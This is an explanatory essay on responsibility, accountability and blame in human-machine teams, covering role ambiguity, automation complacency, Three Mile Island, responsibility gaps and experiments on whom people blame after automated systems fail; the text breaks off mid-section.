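# Role clarity and accountability in human-machine teams: who is responsible when roles are ambiguous

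## What responsibility means when people and machines share a task

A human-machine team is a group in which people and automated systems work on the same task and need one another to finish it. Examples include airline pilots and an autopilot, a doctor and a program that reads scans, and an office worker and an AI agent that drafts and sends invoices. Role clarity means that everyone on the team knows who must do what and who has the last word. When roles are unclear and something goes wrong, it is hard to say who should answer for it, and people often blame the operator, meaning the person who runs, supervises or backs up the automated system at the time. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied responsibility by looking back at events. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that safety engineers also have to look ahead to prevent harm.

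In an invented case, a town's waterworks runs a program that recommends how much chlorine to add to the supply. One night a sensor reads too high because it is dirty, and nobody has the job of cleaning it. The program recommends a lower dose, and the operator on shift presses "approve". No alarm monitors the water that leaves the plant, and within a week two hundred people are ill. The operator says the program had been right every night for eleven months. The program's supplier points to the contract, which requires a human to check every recommendation. The waterworks' managers point to the operator's name on the approval.

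### The senses of "responsible"

Everyone in this dispute may be telling the truth, because they use "responsible" in different senses. The usual way of separating these senses comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt it to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on harm to civilians in war, uses a plainer version from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which phrases the senses as questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it, who must answer for it, and who is liable?

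The uncleaned sensor is a matter of *role responsibility*, the duties a person or organisation has before anything happens. Porter and colleagues divide these into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and hold that machines can have only tasks. The dosing program has the task of computing a dose, but it has no moral or legal duties to the townspeople. It is not a legal person and, on their account, not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, though it is also the dominant view among philosophers. On this view, an inquiry that finds the software at fault must also examine the people and organisations that built, bought and ran it.

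When the operator says that the program got it wrong, he or she is making a claim about *causal responsibility*, which is how far a person's or a machine's own contribution determined the outcome. Porter and colleagues use a yes-or-no version from legal theory, the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The dirty sensor, the program's calculation, the approval and the lack of an alarm were together enough to make people ill. If any one had been missing, the other three would not have been enough, so all four are causes. The test does not rank them. Saying how much the operator contributed requires a graded measure, which is harder to construct.

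Someone who causes harm does not necessarily deserve *moral blame*. Porter and colleagues say blame also requires that the actor could practically have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another. Nobody forced the operator to press the button, but whether the operator could have foreseen the harm depends on what was on the screen. If it showed a recommended dose and nothing about the sensor, blame is hard to justify. People confuse cause with blame so readily that NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether, according to Porter and colleagues.

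*Accountability* means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. It can fall on someone who deserves no blame, as when a new director has to answer to the town council for a predecessor's purchase. In *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, the software engineer Ian Sommerville calls this consequential responsibility and notes that the person who bears it is often not the one who does the work. A manager can delegate a job to a subordinate or a machine and still take the blame or credit. The waterworks instead gave the job to a machine and left the consequences with the operator beside it, who then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

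*Liability* is accountability that the law enforces through damages or criminal penalties. Porter and colleagues explain that in common-law countries, a crime generally requires a forbidden act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence, the civil claim that best fits the waterworks case, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Liability therefore normally requires causation, but vicarious liability is an exception. Under it, an employer such as the waterworks may have to pay for its operator's negligence even if no manager contributed to it.

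### Authority, ability and control

Whether the operator's position was fair depends on the operator's authority, ability and control. *Authority* is permission to decide or act, including permission to override the machine. Permission to steer a car is separate from permission to decide whether the driver or the automation steers. *Ability* is the means to act well, including skill, time, information, tools and staff. *Control* is actual influence over events, and it requires a loop in which someone perceives the situation, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result.

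The principle for fitting these to responsibility is short:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Sommerville's example of responsibility without authority is a manager who is told to cut a department's costs in an organisation that makes its staffing decisions centrally. The operator at the waterworks had authority without ability, being free to refuse any recommendation but unable to tell good ones from bad. Any arrangement in which one party carries out a function and another is accountable for the result is an authority-responsibility mismatch. In the extreme case, the human remains fully responsible for a task that the automation fully controls.

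Nobody can measure these quantities directly. A court may later split the damages eighty to twenty, but beforehand the only statement of who is responsible is usually a sentence in a manual about correct use. The inequalities are better understood as a check on a design. Designers and managers are the ones who can run that check, because they set all three terms before the operator's shift begins.

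Research on "meaningful human control" offers something more concrete. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, uses that term to tie these concepts together. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a NATO working group concluded that a person needs freedom to choose, a way to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The operator's button provided the freedom to choose and a way to affect the system, but the waterworks had done very little to help the operator understand the situation or predict the system's behaviour.

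The engineers Inagaki and Sheridan hold that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context, because human capabilities have limits and authority carries responsibility. Many designers instead follow the simpler rule that the human must always have it. But a person has no time to decide during a failure that is over in two seconds, and so could not use that authority. Giving it to the machine does not make the machine accountable, so someone in design or management has to accept that responsibility.

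### Unclear roles

Researchers define a team partly by its role assignments, and the National Academies committee keeps that definition for teams that include machines. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman dislikes the word "team" here and prefers "supertools", which makes it clearer that the human stays in charge. The committee responds that teammates need not have equal responsibility or authority.

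A role is a position in a group, along with its tasks, duties and permissions. Porter and colleagues say every role should be clear, appropriate to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. A role can be clear without meeting the other conditions. For example, "A human checks every recommendation" is clear, but nobody can do it at three in the morning with no second reading to check against.

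Role ambiguity is uncertainty, before or during the work, about who must do what and who makes the final decision. Sommerville's catalogue of weak points in how organisations assign responsibility covers most of its forms. A duty, such as cleaning the sensor, may be assigned to nobody. Sommerville thinks this is most common where designers have considered only normal operation. Two parties may also hold the same duty, as when the operator and a remote engineer at the supplier both correct the dose. If they understand the duty in the same way, the waterworks only wastes effort, but if they understand it differently, one may undo the other's correction.

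Automation also makes it easy for a duty to pass between person and machine unnoticed. For example, the program might set the dose within certain limits and leave the decision to the operator outside them. Sommerville calls this divided responsibility, and it works as long as the operator knows when the switch happens. If the only sign is a small icon that turns from green to grey, and the operator misses it, the operator still believes the program is in charge while the program waits for an instruction, and for a while nobody controls the dose.

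Ryan and colleagues turn faults like these into a checklist. Specialists draw a diagram of who does what, check every task against prompts such as "missing", "duplicated", "misassigned", "overloaded" and "late", and ask how each fault would affect safety. The checklist is a small part of dividing work between people and machines, and the evidence for it so far is thin, consisting of expert review and two worked examples. But the prompts help distinguish duties that are ambiguous, because they are missing or duplicated, from misassigned or overloaded duties, which can be clear and still be beyond the person who holds them. The duty to supervise an automated system is very often of the second kind.

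### Why supervising a machine is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mostly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is essentially watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

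Taking over requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of watching, an experienced operator may be a novice again, and has to step in just when the process is going wrong and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act at once has to decide with very little information.

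When a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no one can check its decisions as it makes them. At best, the operator can judge whether a result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an impossible task, and describes the job as "very boring but very responsible" when the operator lacks the skill to take over. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Automation may not save on training, because the most successful systems, where operators hardly ever intervene, may need the greatest investment in it.

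Bainbridge also states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch on a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour, which is somewhat too strong. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported on people watching for rare signals over long periods. Their detection declined with time on the task, robustly so after the first half hour, but a decline does not mean that people miss every signal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the work since. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so an employer who responds to a missed warning with a memo about vigilance may not prevent another.

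Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that it is still unsettled, after 75 years, why detection declines. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, want more evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. The data rarely separate these explanations cleanly, partly because watchers raise so few false alarms. Expectation seems to play a large part. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports the idea that people begin by overestimating how often signals will come, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. They also caution against applying laboratory results directly to real work. Still, if expectation works similarly outside the laboratory, an operator whose machine fails once a year will learn not to expect failures.

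*Automation complacency* is the decline in a person's monitoring when a system seldom fails. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and most operators do have other tasks besides monitoring. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. The review explains it mainly by how operators allocate their attention, so the name is unfortunate in suggesting a fault of character.

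Bainbridge's argument now also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a job on their own. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of these agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. They also argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. Their position paper relies on other people's findings, so it makes the worry plausible but does not measure the problem.

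In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then had 36 people oversee a coding agent through a series of programming tasks. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in others it had a defect that caused a visible failure, and in others it had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many were highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them. Bainbridge recommended in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a dosing program that keeps calculating from a dirty sensor fails without an obvious sign.

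## Why blame falls on the nearest human operator

If the town in the invented waterworks case held an inquiry, it would first find the approval with the operator's name on it. The other contributions would take longer to find, because there would be no signed record of someone failing to clean a sensor, and the engineer who left out an alarm may have changed jobs years ago. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that accidents with automated systems tend to follow this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish argues, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

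Automation spreads control among many people. Designers decide what a system will do and display, managers decide on maintenance and training, and regulators decide what to inspect. They all affect an event from a distance, while the operator is present when it happens. Yet the rules about who is accountable often date from when the operator did the whole job. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this, no matter how much of the flight the software controls.

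Certification can clear the machine of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take back control. If the pilot then fails to cope, the software has officially done nothing wrong, so only the pilot is left to blame. Elish applies this reasoning to Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over.

Publicity also directs blame towards the operator, because news reports appear long before investigators finish and concentrate on the people who were at the controls. Elish thinks "scapegoat" is too weak a word because the structure of the system directs blame towards the operator whether or not anyone wants it to. She limits the claim to cultural blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. But she expects press accounts to influence official reports, and suspects that people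 who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

### Three Mile Island

Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Unit 2 had been in commercial service for three months when, at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. After eight seconds, the reactor shut itself down. So far the plant had responded as designed. But a reactor still gives off heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, so it must keep its cooling water. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open.

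The control room's indicator light for that valve showed only that the system had sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

About two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, emergency pumps came on automatically and began to inject 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the accident concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

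The operators did this because they thought the reactor had too much water. They judged the amount by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and that level was rising. But water in the reactor was turning to steam, which pushed the remaining water up into the tank even as the reactor emptied. Instruments showed the temperature and pressure, but none showed directly that the combination meant boiling. The operators' training had also taught them never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure then becomes hard to control.

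More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. But the operators also missed signs they could have read. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as evidence of an open valve. The shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat, partly because a leak had kept that pipe hot during normal operation. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, after the water had fallen below the top of the core. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant, and the commission judged that the main health effect was mental stress.

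Much of what misled the operators involved problems that had occurred before. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. According to the President's Commission, the company neither told its customers about these failures nor stressed them in its own training. The valve at Three Mile Island had also stuck open a year earlier, and the plant responded by installing the light that showed only the signal sent to the valve.

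In September 1977 a valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators there had wrongly interfered with the emergency injection too. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An engineer at another utility raised a similar concern in April 1978 and waited nine months for a reply. An official at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had predicted the operators' error in January 1978, but the commission did not warn the utilities either.

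The companies' duties were also unclear. A service company within the parent group, General Public Utilities, had the final say on the plant's design but admitted it lacked expertise in some areas. It then handed the plant to a subsidiary, Metropolitan Edison, which did not have the knowledge or staff to run it properly. Management decisions were split between the site, the subsidiary and the parent. Consultants had recommended in 1977 that the group clarify some of these roles, but it did not bring management together until after the accident. The relief valve fell outside the quality assurance programme because nobody had classified it as "safety-related".

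The operators, by contrast, had a clear role and were officially qualified for it. Their training met the regulator's standard, and candidates from the plant scored above the national average in its licensing examinations. But the standard did not prepare them for this accident. In terms of the earlier inequality, they had authority over the pumps without the ability to use it well.

### The verdict on the operators

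Elish quotes a line from the commission's overview to show that even a critical inquiry contrasted human failure with sound machinery. The commissioners wrote that the equipment was so good that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. In context, the line is less hard on the operators than it looks. Just before it, the commissioners explain that by "people-related" problems they mean not only the shortcomings of individuals but the whole system that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants. Just after it, they list the people with whom they found problems, including managers and the regulator. "Human failures" therefore covers whoever failed to follow up on the engineer's warning, as well as the operator at the pump controls.

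Elsewhere, though, the President's Commission does single out the operators, calling inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. It agrees with other investigators that the operators could have kept the event small, but adds that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes". The commissioners thought the training, the procedures and the control room made an accident like this "eventually inevitable".

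These conclusions are compatible. Cutting the water was a necessary part of the accident, and the conditions at the plant made it likely that some crew would eventually do it, but a headline has room for only one of these points. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and Elish notes that an Associated Press story on the regulator's findings mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Time's *Human error is to blame* covered the regulator's investigation that summer. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* used the commission's phrase, which someone who read only the headline would probably take to mean the operators.

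Press coverage varied, however. A year after the accident, Time reported that the commission had put "only small blame on the operators" and had aimed its criticism at the training system. The formal penalties fell on the company rather than the operators. In January 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined Metropolitan Edison $155,000 and called its management controls inadequate. The fine would have been $717,000 without a legal cap. A grand jury later indicted the company over falsified leak tests from before the accident. ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984* recounts that the company pleaded guilty to one count, paid $45,000 in penalties and set up a $1 million fund for emergency planning. The regulator did not fine an individual operator at any plant until 1988.

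The operators at Three Mile Island lost mainly their reputations. The American Nuclear Society's *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle* describes a "court of public and industry opinion" that blamed operator error. This fits Elish's claim about cultural blame, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the law punishes operators for what their managers did.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

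Elish assumes that other people deserve a share of the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias describes a situation in which perhaps nobody does. He starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they control it, which requires them to know how it will behave and to be able to act on that knowledge. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible for its defects, and the operator is responsible for its use. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while in service, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can still predict its behaviour. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible under traditional concepts of responsibility.

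Three Mile Island was very different from this because no part of the plant learned, an engineer had foreseen the failure more than a year ahead, and there were too many candidates for blame. A closer example would be a dosing program that retrained itself every night on the day's readings and learned a dangerous rule that nobody wrote and no reasonable test would have found.

Matthias is concerned with who deserves blame, whereas Elish studies who receives it in practice. Elish accepts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that computing creates gaps in accountability, for example because many people contribute to a program and because companies own software without accepting liability for it. She adds that the operator may absorb the blame in such cases. The legal scholar John Danaher similarly worried in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who want to punish someone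 but can find nobody who deserves it may settle on a scapegoat.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think that Matthias treated several problems as one. In a culpability gap, no one can fittingly be blamed or punished. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain their part to those affected, as when the waterworks operator does not know why the program set the dose it did. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot give citizens such an explanation. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm, when people who build or run a system do not know their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. These gaps can have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones, so they can also occur in systems that never learn, such as Three Mile Island, which had a wide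 active responsibility gap.

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), argue that either a harm is nobody's fault, so no blame is missing, or the designers, manufacturers or regulators behind the machine are indirectly to blame. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), holds that responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies.

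The disagreement is largely about whether unpredictability is an excuse. A manufacturer may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do, but it can still know that the machine is unpredictable and choose whether to sell it. That is a good reply to Matthias in most cases likely to reach a court. It is less satisfying when the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can call the resulting harm blameless, but the people injured still need compensation and may want someone to answer to them.

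The diagnosis people accept affects which systems they should build and which laws they should pass. Someone who accepts Elish's would give operators better information and more usable controls. At Three Mile Island, that would have started with a light wired to the valve itself. Elish suggests rethinking certification to cover how people and machines interact. A lawmaker who agreed would also hesitate to name the operator as the final authority by default.

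None of this would close Matthias's gap, because a better display cannot show behavior that nobody can predict. Designers could instead stop the machine from learning once it is in service. Lawmakers could keep learning machines out of dangerous jobs, or use strict liability or an insurance fund to compensate victims without proof of fault. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons if no one could be responsible for what they did.

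Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that compensation leaves most of the problem unsolved, because paying people doesn't explain what went wrong or train anyone. They want designers and institutions to aim for meaningful human control, in which the system responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person involved understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap would have regulators set a limit on acceptable risk and hold developers to it. This approach suits Three Mile Island better than a compensation fund, which could have paid the plant's neighbours without giving anyone at Babcock & Wilcox a reason to pass on the warning.

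### How far Elish's claim holds

Elish chose famous accidents in which people blamed the operators. Such cases can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. To measure that, a researcher would have to list accidents involving automation without regard to who got the blame, then count how often the operator was blamed. Experiments on how people assign blame avoid some of this problem because the experimenter chooses the cases before anyone assigns blame.

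Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. A software fault made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the technician gave another. The lawsuits went against the manufacturer rather than the technician, and a *New York Times* headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake". Elish offers several explanations. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technician had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. Three Mile Island differed in all these respects, so comparing the two cases cannot show which factor protected the technician.

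Operators sometimes deserve blame. In 1988, fines went to 33 present or former operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for "sleeping and/or other acts of inattention to duty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. It would be odd to say that these operators were only taking the blame for someone else's failure, even if supervising a machine at night is a badly designed job, as Bainbridge argued. Their company also faced a much larger fine, so blaming operators need not mean excusing managers.

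The Davis-Besse incident is the closest thing to a test of whether the operators at Three Mile Island were at fault, and the result is mixed. A different crew, with a similar reactor and similar misleading readings, also cut back the emergency water, which suggests that the situation caused the mistake. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, later defended the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014). But his crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, while the crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent power, which made its emergency easier, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to skill.

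Calling blame "misplaced" means that it exceeds the operator's share of control, but Elish has no way to measure that share. The operators at Three Mile Island seem to have had a great deal of control if one counts the fact that they could have saved the core by leaving the pumps alone, but very little if one counts the instruments and training that pointed them towards the wrong choice. Every operator of an automated system has limited control in some sense, so without a measure of control that is independent of the blame, the term "moral crumple zone" could fit any operator who has been criticised.

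## Experiments on whom people blame

Experimenters can use written scenarios to make a comparison that a real accident such as Three Mile Island doesn't allow, between an operator working with a machine and the same operator working with a human. Participants read a short account of a failure and rate how responsible each party is. The operator's partner is automated in some versions and human in others. If the operator does the same thing in both versions and the ratings differ, the partner explains the difference. Elish's cases lack this benchmark of how much blame the same person would get when working with another human.

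### An AI teammate or a human one

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with English-speaking members of an online panel. In each, a two-member team at a lender processes loan applications, and an investigation finds that the team made a mistake but does not identify which member made it. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more of it to the human they were rating. That human was either the participant, who imagined being on the team, or an employee in the story.

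| The team's mistake | Participants | Person rated | Partner is an AI | Partner is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | 302 | Self | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances | 602, with the row below | Employee | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | | Employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay | 296 | Self | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending | 601, with the row below | Employee | 64 | 55 |
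| Discriminatory lending | | Self | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, the human's share of responsibility was about 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human colleague. Whether the mistake had harmed clients or only made another team work overtime made no detectable difference. People assigned less responsibility to themselves than to an employee in the story, but both figures were higher with an AI partner. The higher share did not always mean that people blamed the human more than the AI. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner put slightly less than half the responsibility on themselves.

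Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*, or how free someone or something seems to be in choosing its own actions. They argue that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and so assume that any discretion the team had belonged to the human. In the experiment with 602 people, participants also rated the relative autonomy of the two team members on a 100-point scale. They put the human at about 70 when the partner was an AI and about 53 when it was another employee. In a statistical analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference in responsibility.

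That leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have described the human as freer in order to justify the blame they had just given. The researchers tested two other explanations and found no support for either: that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, and that people excuse an AI because they think it has less of a mind.

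The researchers did not preregister the studies. Preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best. The first experiment's result is fairly weak on its own, but the later results are much stronger and in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Whether real employees would take on extra blame is less certain, because a participant who accepts blame for an imaginary loan loses nothing by it. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people did a task beside a virtual agent that could also act. They reported feeling less responsible for the outcome, although their brain activity tracked their own actions more closely. Feeling responsible during a task differs from accepting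 responsibility after an audit, so this result and the loan result can both be right.

### Taking over from a machine

The loan scenarios do not specify who did what. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the legal scholar Joseph Avery studied handoffs, in which a machine passes control or a decision to a person shortly before harm occurs. Avery recruited US citizens eligible for jury service. Thirty of them read sixteen reports of crashes in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the conditions were, and how long after the handoff the crash happened.

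Participants rated fault on a scale where 0 meant definitely the driver, 50 meant both equally, and 100 meant definitely the AI. The average was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. Avery then replaced the AI on the scale with its developers for one group of 30 people and with the company that created it for another. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so people were hardly more willing to blame the developers or the company than the AI.

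Another 35 people each read one report and answered separate questions about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause, including proximate cause, the legal term for a cause connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. Their answers did not differ significantly between questions. Lay people may therefore merge the senses of "responsible" that philosophers and lawyers separate, though 35 people are too few to rule out modest differences.

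Avery calls the tendency to blame the person who receives a handoff "fumble bias". The car experiments alone don't establish that it is a bias. In some reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, and it is reasonable to hold a driver responsible for driving. Participants also read that the AI had proved itself in testing and on the road, which gave them a reason to suspect the human. The experiments had no version with two human drivers, so the ratings might reflect who was driving last rather than any leniency towards machines.

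Avery addressed the last problem in an experiment with 130 people about bail. In the scenario, an adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 would be more usual, and the judge follows the recommendation. The defendant cannot pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dismissed. Auditors later suspect racial bias. The adviser was an AI for half the participants and a human expert with the same record for the other half.

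On a scale from 0 (entirely the judge's fault) to 100 (entirely the adviser's fault), the average rating was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert. People put more of the fault on the judge when the advice came from a machine. With a human adviser, the result was not significantly different from an even split. This is better evidence of bias than the car experiments, but the effect is much smaller.

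The experiments agree more on whom people blame than on why. Avery explains the blame by moral capacity. Participants rated the judge 63 out of 100 on the moral capacity the task required, the human expert 50, and the AI 18, and parties with higher scores received more fault. But the analysis combined people and machines, so any other difference between them could have produced the same correlation. Nyilasy and colleagues' measure of mind included the ability to tell right from wrong, but it did not explain their effect. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a humanlike mind.

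The tendency may be fairly easy to correct. Avery gave the AI version of the bail case to another 80 people and told half of them about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average moved from 38.3 to 49.4, almost an even split. The added text said plainly that handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. Opinions also varied more among those who read it, and Avery suggests that some may have blamed the judge even more after learning that people who receive handoffs typically perform badly.

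### Two drivers, one car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, examined whether blame depends on who made the error. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver and a secondary driver, whose job was to watch the first and step in if necessary. Each driver could be a human or a machine. A machine primary driver with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse resembles Toyota's Guardian system.

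In one version, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made almost no difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. In the other version, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away, so both were at fault. In an experiment with 786 people, participants rated the human in this version about 17 points higher than the machine on 100-point scales of blame and causal responsibility.

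The difference arose largely because participants judged the machine more leniently when a human was present. A machine that drove into the pedestrian scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human, although it behaved identically in both cases. In a second experiment, a fully automated car scored 76 by itself and 60 with a human backup. If people react the same way outside the experiments, a manufacturer could reduce its share of the blame by adding a human supervisor, even one who had little chance of preventing the crash.

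The gap varied widely. It was about 17 points in each of the first two experiments, 11 when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles, and less than 3 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read similar articles. The researchers stress that most demographic groups in that sample leaned the same way. But the national figure is the best guide to what the American public thinks, so anyone who cites the study as evidence that people blame drivers more than cars should also say how small the gap was in that sample.

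### The manual-mode effect

Many systems have a manual mode that lets a person take control, and designers usually regard it as a safeguard. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers held people more responsible when a manual mode existed, even if those people had no time or ability to use it.

In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car in 2035 that swerved into traffic and badly injured two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Participants judged the owner more harshly when the manual mode existed, on seven-point scales of responsibility, anger and deserved punishment. The same pattern appeared in scenarios about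 a surgical robot that mistook an artery for a tumour, a program that missed a cancer on a scan, and a stock-picking program that put all of a widow's money into one failing company.

In a later experiment, 454 Americans were asked about a self-driving car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and could more easily imagine the human preventing it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame. Participants still blamed the human when they knew that the AI was generally the safer driver, perhaps because they imagined that a person would have done better at that moment.

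In terms of the earlier inequality, a manual mode gives a person authority without necessarily giving them ability, and observers seem to treat the authority as enough for blame. But only the owner of the car with the manual mode could choose between modes, so some of the extra blame may be for choosing the autonomous mode rather than for having a switch.

In each of these scenarios, participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the individual, and the manual mode only narrowed the difference. When Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice of self-driving cars, most preferred one with a manual mode, which would make them easier to blame, even though it cost 10 per cent more and the car drove better by itself.

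### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments suggest the opposite. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver after a crash, even though the cars were only partly automated and drivers had to be ready to take control.

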